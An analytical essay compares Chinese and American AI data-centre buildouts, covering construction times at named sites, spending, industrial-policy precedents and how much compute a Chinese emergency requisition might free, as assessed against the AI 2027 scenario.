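McFaul and colleagues found many new military suppliers, but they write that these firms still face high barriers and that state companies remain protected from competition for major weapons. They could not tell whether the fusion policy had brought in the new suppliers. China's technology industry grew enormously in the same years, and some of its companies would have looked for military customers even without the policy.

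Corruption has made procurement worse. The authorities expelled the former defence minister Li Shangfu from the Party in 2024 and accused him of corrupting the military equipment system. In August 2026 they were still asking the public for information about improper purchasing by the Rocket Force, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Lin Ying-yu, a Taiwanese military scholar, told the newspaper that abuses in the old mobilization system may be one reason for revising the law.

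The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly describe different products. The PLA can easily buy a translation program or download a model. It is much harder for a private firm to become the main supplier of a missile system, or for a general to move a secret training run into a commercial data centre at short notice. The legal power to seize the data centre exists, but nobody has tested how long it would take to put it to use.

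No public evidence shows that the PLA uses the national computing network. In Ginger River Review's translation, Liu Yunjie's case for the network mentions national defence only as something that a shortage of computing could harm. A highlighted line in Hanso's analysis of East Data, West Computing claims that the project's infrastructure already enables joint operations on the battlefield, but the body text claims only that the military might use it for such tasks.

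The absence of evidence of military users is not very reassuring, since such users would be unlikely to disclose themselves. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organizations, including the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and accused them of building machines that the military used. If the accusation is correct, military researchers were using individual centres long before China had a national network to connect them.

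## Whether central direction is faster than the market

Officials can decide in an afternoon to build a data centre or take one over. A fair measure of speed runs from that decision to the day a capable user can run work on the machines. By that measure, a data centre without machines or a cluster without usable software is still unfinished.

Some of the work happens in parallel, because a company can order chips while builders are still pouring concrete. The total is therefore roughly

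time to usable compute = the longer of (site time) and (chip time) + set-up time

Suppose a site takes 18 months to permit, build and connect to the grid, while the chips take 30 months to arrive. Installing the machines and adapting software then takes 3 months, so users get the machines after 33 months. A government that cuts the site work to 12 months saves no time overall, because the chips still arrive in month 30. If the chips came in month 10, the same cut would save 6 months.

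### Where each country loses time

The American grid is slow to expand. Permits, studies and construction take about five years for a typical solar, wind or battery project, and about ten for a transmission line, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. One utility, AEP Ohio, paused all new data-centre connections. Technology companies get round the grid by building gas plants beside their data centres, partly because these can be built fairly quickly, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, so this works best for companies that ordered early.

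China's planners treat power and computing as one problem. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that on 8 May 2026 four central bodies issued a joint plan for a secure, green energy supply for AI by 2027. It also reports that the main technical difficulty is the grid, not the total amount of electricity. It is too early to judge the plan, but large sites in Inner Mongolia were already running within two years of the first land clearing.

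Permits come quickly in China, where the land system makes it easier than in the United States to build in convenient places, as Irene and Nick note. But a quick permit saves very little time if the data centre has no legal source of chips. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved data centres that were to hold more than 115,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which American rules barred from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

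Money has not been the main obstacle in the United States. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in *AI data centers*, Epoch AI judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That could change. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of five large American companies would soon exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to sustain that spending, whereas a Chinese state operator might keep building through a bad year.

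The longest wait in China is for chips. DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make (TechNode, 2026). Software adds to the delay. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

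The biggest American sites seldom lack users, because the owner usually has work for the chips or can find somebody who does. Colossus 1, the SpaceXAI site that set the record for computing capacity in September 2024, now serves a rival developer, Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. In China, good sites near customers fill up too, but some local governments built centres without finding customers first.

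### Build times at named sites

Epoch AI dates construction largely from satellite pictures, so readers can compare sites without relying on press releases. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* follows a campus that the data-centre company VNET is building, possibly for ByteDance, and its *Huawei Horinger* follows Huawei's own site near Hohhot.

| Site | Land clearing began | First building working | Size reached |
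|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | March 2024 | July 2025, after 15 months | 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 megawatts after 20 months |
| Huawei, Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025, after 20 months | 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts after 34 months |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that building a data centre in the United States takes about three years, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post. But Epoch AI, using satellite imagery, finds that the largest AI data centres, most of them American, go from empty land to operation in under two years, about as fast as the two Chinese sites. The dates are not perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and working machines for American sites but three months for VNET. About two months of any Chinese lead would therefore come from this difference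 in assumptions.

The American sites are much bigger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt at between 1 and 3.6 years. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. The gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, which can take nearly 30 percent of a site's power. Excluding these overheads, the slowest American site still added about 17 megawatts a month, compared with 11 at VNET and 5 at Horinger. The comparison somewhat overstates the American advantage, because the American group contains only sites that their owners planned to expand to a gigawatt.

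The American data center Colossus 2 also has more than twice as much compute per megawatt as VNET's Horinger site. Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute, so Colossus 2 must have around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so an error in one of them probably does not explain the gap.

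Construction at VNET has slowed. The first five buildings took roughly a year each, but builders cleared the land for the next four in late 2024 and had not finished the structures by mid-2026. Epoch AI gives no reason. A chip shortage could explain the delay, since a company has little reason to rush a building if it can't get the chips to fill it.

Comparing private with state-run building inside China is harder, because no state-run site seems to have an equally detailed public record. Even VNET's project is not purely private, since the company signed its agreement with the city and with Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, which belongs to a provincial state-owned group. VNET built faster than Huawei, perhaps because a commercial customer was waiting, but two sites are a very small sample.

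State projects can move quickly. The Zhengzhou node doubled to 60,000 accelerators in about two months. Shenzhen switched on a cluster built entirely with Chinese chips in March 2026, according to Global Times (2026). Its 11,000 petaflops equal about 11,000 H100s if the figure is in FP16. Customers took all of the first phase, nearly 50 companies, universities and institutes signed up for the second, and overall utilization was 92 percent, according to DIGITIMES. The cluster is close to Shenzhen's many AI companies, and its utilization is far above the figures from the remote western centres, though the 92 percent may describe allocated chips instead of busy ones.

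Alibaba's private campus in Zhangbei, in one of the official hubs, has plenty of power but weak chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists it with nearly the same power as Horinger but only 32,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, because Alibaba probably filled it with Nvidia H20s. More electricity or a faster permit would not have given it better chips.

Central direction saves time mainly on land and power, which China already provided fairly quickly. The longest wait in China is for chips, and the state can shorten it only by investing years ahead. Central direction might save more time for American companies, which often wait longest for a grid connection.

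### How the spending compares

China's plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years, as reported by Bloomberg, comes to about 59 billion dollars a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about 725 billion dollars in 2026. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* compares the five-year Chinese total with the one-year American total, which makes the gap look much smaller than it is. It also notes that the Chinese plan excludes private companies and that building costs less in China, both of which narrow the gap.

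Goldman Sachs expected China's internet companies to spend about 70 billion dollars in 2026, according to Introl. Adding this brings the Chinese total to 129 billion dollars a year. The official estimate of 4 trillion yuan for the whole computing network comes to about 116 billion dollars a year, so the total is at least plausible.

The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that buildings and power equipment make up a third of the spending and cost half as much in China. Epoch AI's cost estimates do not provide better numbers, because the ones for Horinger, VNET and Zhangbei all come to about $38 million a megawatt, which suggests that it applied one standard cost to all three.

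| What the Chinese figure includes | China, dollars a year | Four American companies, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported state programme | 59 billion | 725 billion | 12 |
| State programme and internet companies | 129 billion | 725 billion | 5.6 |
| The same, adjusted for cheaper building | Worth 172 billion | 725 billion | 4.2 |

Chip prices widen the gap further, and cheap construction does very little to offset it. A dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys more than six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on an Ascend 950DT at its September 2026 price. If both countries put two-thirds of the money into chips, and Chinese buyers bought only Ascends, the American companies would get over 30 times as much arithmetic and about 11 times as much bandwidth.

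These ratios are approximate. The American total covers worldwide capital spending, including warehouses and ordinary servers, but leaves out other big builders such as SpaceX. Beijing has not confirmed the Chinese programme, and the Chinese companies spend some of their money on computing abroad. Still, four American companies are spending several times as much as the Chinese state and China's internet companies combined, and better coordination cannot make up for a difference that large.

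### The arguments for and against direction

The best argument for central direction is that it can coordinate work that no single company is responsible for. A data-centre company cannot order a transmission line, and a grid company may not want to build one for customers who might never come. A government can tell both to start building at the same time. It can also bear losses for longer than most investors, as it did with the memory maker CXMT, and promise a market to chip designers who would otherwise hesitate to expand.

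These advantages would matter more if power became scarcer than chips. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant expects China to be well behind in 2027 but gives it a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then China may have its own EUV lithography, and American companies may face power shortages that China avoids. The argument depends heavily on the success of China's EUV programme.

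The main complaint against central direction is that planners know too little about what developers need and have reasons not to find out. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report hearing at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July that China's system assesses regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A data centre can help with most of these during construction, even if it never gets a customer. The national target of 9,800 EFLOPS has a similar weakness, because idle chips count towards it.

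Policy slogans can mislead investors as well as officials. Caixin Global reports that shares in Datang International Power Generation rose more than 130 percent in a month after it launched a solar plant in a cloud-computing hub. Datang had invested only in the power side and had no project combining power with computing.

Private companies also misjudge demand, but they lose their own money and tend to stop sooner. A provincial government that has built too much can borrow again, and neighbouring provinces may be overbuilding for the same customers.

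### What earlier industrial policy achieved

Shipbuilding is the best-measured test of such arguments. China set out in the 2000s to become the world's largest shipbuilder, and Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur evaluated the result in *China's Industrial Policy* (2019). Because nobody had published a full list of the subsidies, they estimated shipyards' costs from prices and output, and treated the otherwise unexplained fall in Chinese costs after 2006 as government support. They then simulated the industry without that support, letting firms decide whether to enter, invest, produce or leave.

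The policy worked quickly, raising investment by about 140 percent and China's share of the world market by more than 40 percent. With subsidies, 143 firms entered the industry, compared with 64 in the simulation without them. But many of the new firms were inefficient, and the industry became fragmented, with a lot of idle capacity. The economists concluded that subsidizing production and investment could make sense for a country that wanted market share, but that subsidizing entry was wasteful. The subsidies would also have been more effective if the government had favoured productive yards and spent more in slumps.

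Much of the local spending on data centres looks like support for entry, since it pays newcomers to open additional sites. Money for CXMT's factories is closer to the kind of subsidy that worked in shipbuilding. But shipyards could buy all the steel they wanted on the world market, while data centres cannot buy high-bandwidth memory as freely, so subsidies should produce idle buildings sooner in computing than they did in shipbuilding, and extra output later.

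Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor is a cautionary example from chipmaking. The company started in 2017 with a district government's backing and a plan to invest about 128 billion yuan in making 14 nm and 7 nm chips, although its founders had no track record in the industry. It hired a well-known former TSMC executive and imported a lithography machine, which it then pledged to a bank for a loan. In 2020 district officials admitted that the project was badly short of money and took it over. The company dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having produced a commercial chip.

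Hongxin's failure shows how poorly a district government can judge a technical project. The officials could see the buildings and the famous executive, but they could not tell whether the company could make a chip. This one failure is not enough to reject the policy, since SMIC and CXMT also depended on public money and now make chips that China badly needs.

### The centralized project in *AI 2027*

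All these policies leave most decisions to many owners. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, imagines a much more drastic step. They presented the scenario as a best guess at how AI might develop and said it was not a recommendation.

In the story, China's leader commits to AI in mid-2026 and starts to nationalize AI research. Companies first share ideas, then computing, while the best researchers gradually merge into a group under a fictional company called DeepCent. The government sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone.

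According to the scenario's notes, the shares are not higher because Chinese companies need the other half of the compute for services such as social-network recommendations, much of that half sits in small, scattered clusters, and other buyers have already secured many of the new chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the zone at 2 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts by early 2027, and at 5 million H100-equivalents later that year.

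The 2 million figure looks too high even under the scenario's own assumptions. China has 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and doubles its compute in about a year, so it would gain roughly 1.5 million by February 2027. Ninety percent of that gain is 1.35 million, so the zone would have to take in many older chips to reach 2 million.

| | Scenario, mid-2026 | Events to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
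| China's compute | 3 million H100-equivalents | 2.2 million on paper, by the official count for June |
| Growth over the year before | Double | 2.8 times, by the official count |
| Huawei's output over that year | 2 million chips | Around 1 million, judging by Epoch AI's annual estimates |
| Lag behind American models | About 6 months | 4–8 months, depending on the test |
| Compute working for one group | Almost 50 percent | No such group; VNET's campus has about 6 percent |
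| New chips going to one site | Over 80 percent | DeepSeek's reported order equals 9 percent of Huawei's 2026 compute |

The technical forecasts held up fairly well. Kokotajlo and Lifland overestimated the number of Huawei chips but underestimated their speed, and the two errors largely cancel out. They assumed that a 910C was two-fifths as fast as an H100, but on paper it is about four-fifths as fast. They also expected China to legally import about a million Nvidia chips, which mostly did not happen. Their figure of 12 percent for China's share of the world's AI compute falls between later estimates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 15 percent, while 80,000 Hours reports a sixteenfold American lead, which would imply 4 or 5 percent.

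The political forecast was wrong, at least about timing. China's AI companies still compete with one another, and there is no public sign of a merged laboratory or a zone at Tianwan. The state is instead buying influence, which falls far short of taking over companies' chips. Graylin says DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Forkast also mentions state-backed investors in the company. But Graylin reports that start-ups often resist state money because government ownership makes it harder to sell abroad.

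The nearest thing to the imagined zone may be a "data island" near the eastern city of Wuhu, where Huawei and the three state telecom operators are putting large data centres side by side. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* gives its reported cost as $37 billion. However, it has the ordinary purpose of speeding up inference for people in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing.

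### What an emergency order could free

A government that wanted the scenario's project in a hurry could order owners to hand over existing machines. A rough estimate of the result is

usable compute = national total × share suited to training × share at large sites × share that owners can free

Each share applies to what remains after the previous step. All three shares are guesses, though the known sites give some guidance. If China's 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each had only about 10,000, they would hold between 9 and 24 percent of the national total, and some are much larger.

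| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total, H100-equivalents | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Suited to training | 30 percent | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| At large sites | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Owners can free | 30 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| Usable compute | 40,000 | 165,000 | 620,000 |
| Compared with Colossus 2 | 3 percent | 14 percent | About half |

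In the middle case, the freed chips would be more than enough for a model like DeepSeek's. At 30 percent of peak speed, 165,000 H100-equivalents could do the calculations for V4-Pro's initial training in two to three days. The leading American model in *AI 2027* takes 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, about 400 times as many. The freed chips would need more than two and a half years to do that many, while Colossus 2 would need about four months.

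Those times assume that the freed chips work as one machine, which they would not, because they would be scattered over many sites and come from different makers. The government could do better by taking over all of VNET's campus and Huawei's Horinger site, both in Inner Mongolia, which together have 204,000 H100-equivalents, more than the middle case. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest another way to limit traffic between sites, with one campus training the model, another producing practice data for it, and a third running experiments. This suits scattered chips much better than a single run does, but the main run can then be no larger than the biggest site can handle.

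An order inside China would also not reach some of the best hardware that Chinese companies use. Graylin and colleagues report that these companies still do most of their frontier training on recent Nvidia chips abroad, through foreign partners. Chinese officials cannot requisition a data centre in Malaysia, and the US government might cut off access to it in an emergency.

Customers would notice quickly. If the 165,000 H100-equivalents had been answering requests with V4-Pro at a tenth of peak speed, they could have produced about 29 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of what all Chinese models processed daily in March 2026. The government could reduce the damage by starting with idle chips and those used for experiments, but the large sites with the best chips are also the most likely to be busy.

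The effect on investment could be worse. Suppose China's internet companies feared another seizure and cut their 70 billion dollars of yearly spending by a fifth. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for the VNET campus, about 68,000 dollars per H100-equivalent, the missing 14 billion would have paid for 205,000 H100-equivalents. One year's lost investment would exceed everything the middle case had freed. (While chips are scarce, other buyers would take some of those the companies gave up, so the real loss would be smaller. Companies might also move more of their computing abroad, which would make it larger.)

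Redirecting new chips, as the scenario's planners mostly do, would cause less disruption because nobody depends on them yet. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, but over 40 percent of that is the 950PR, which has too little memory bandwidth to be a good training chip. Eighty percent of the rest is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or a third of Colossus 2's compute. Collecting them would take a year, and Epoch AI finds that the compute at the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. If that continued, the Chinese cluster would open with about a tenth of the compute of the world's largest.
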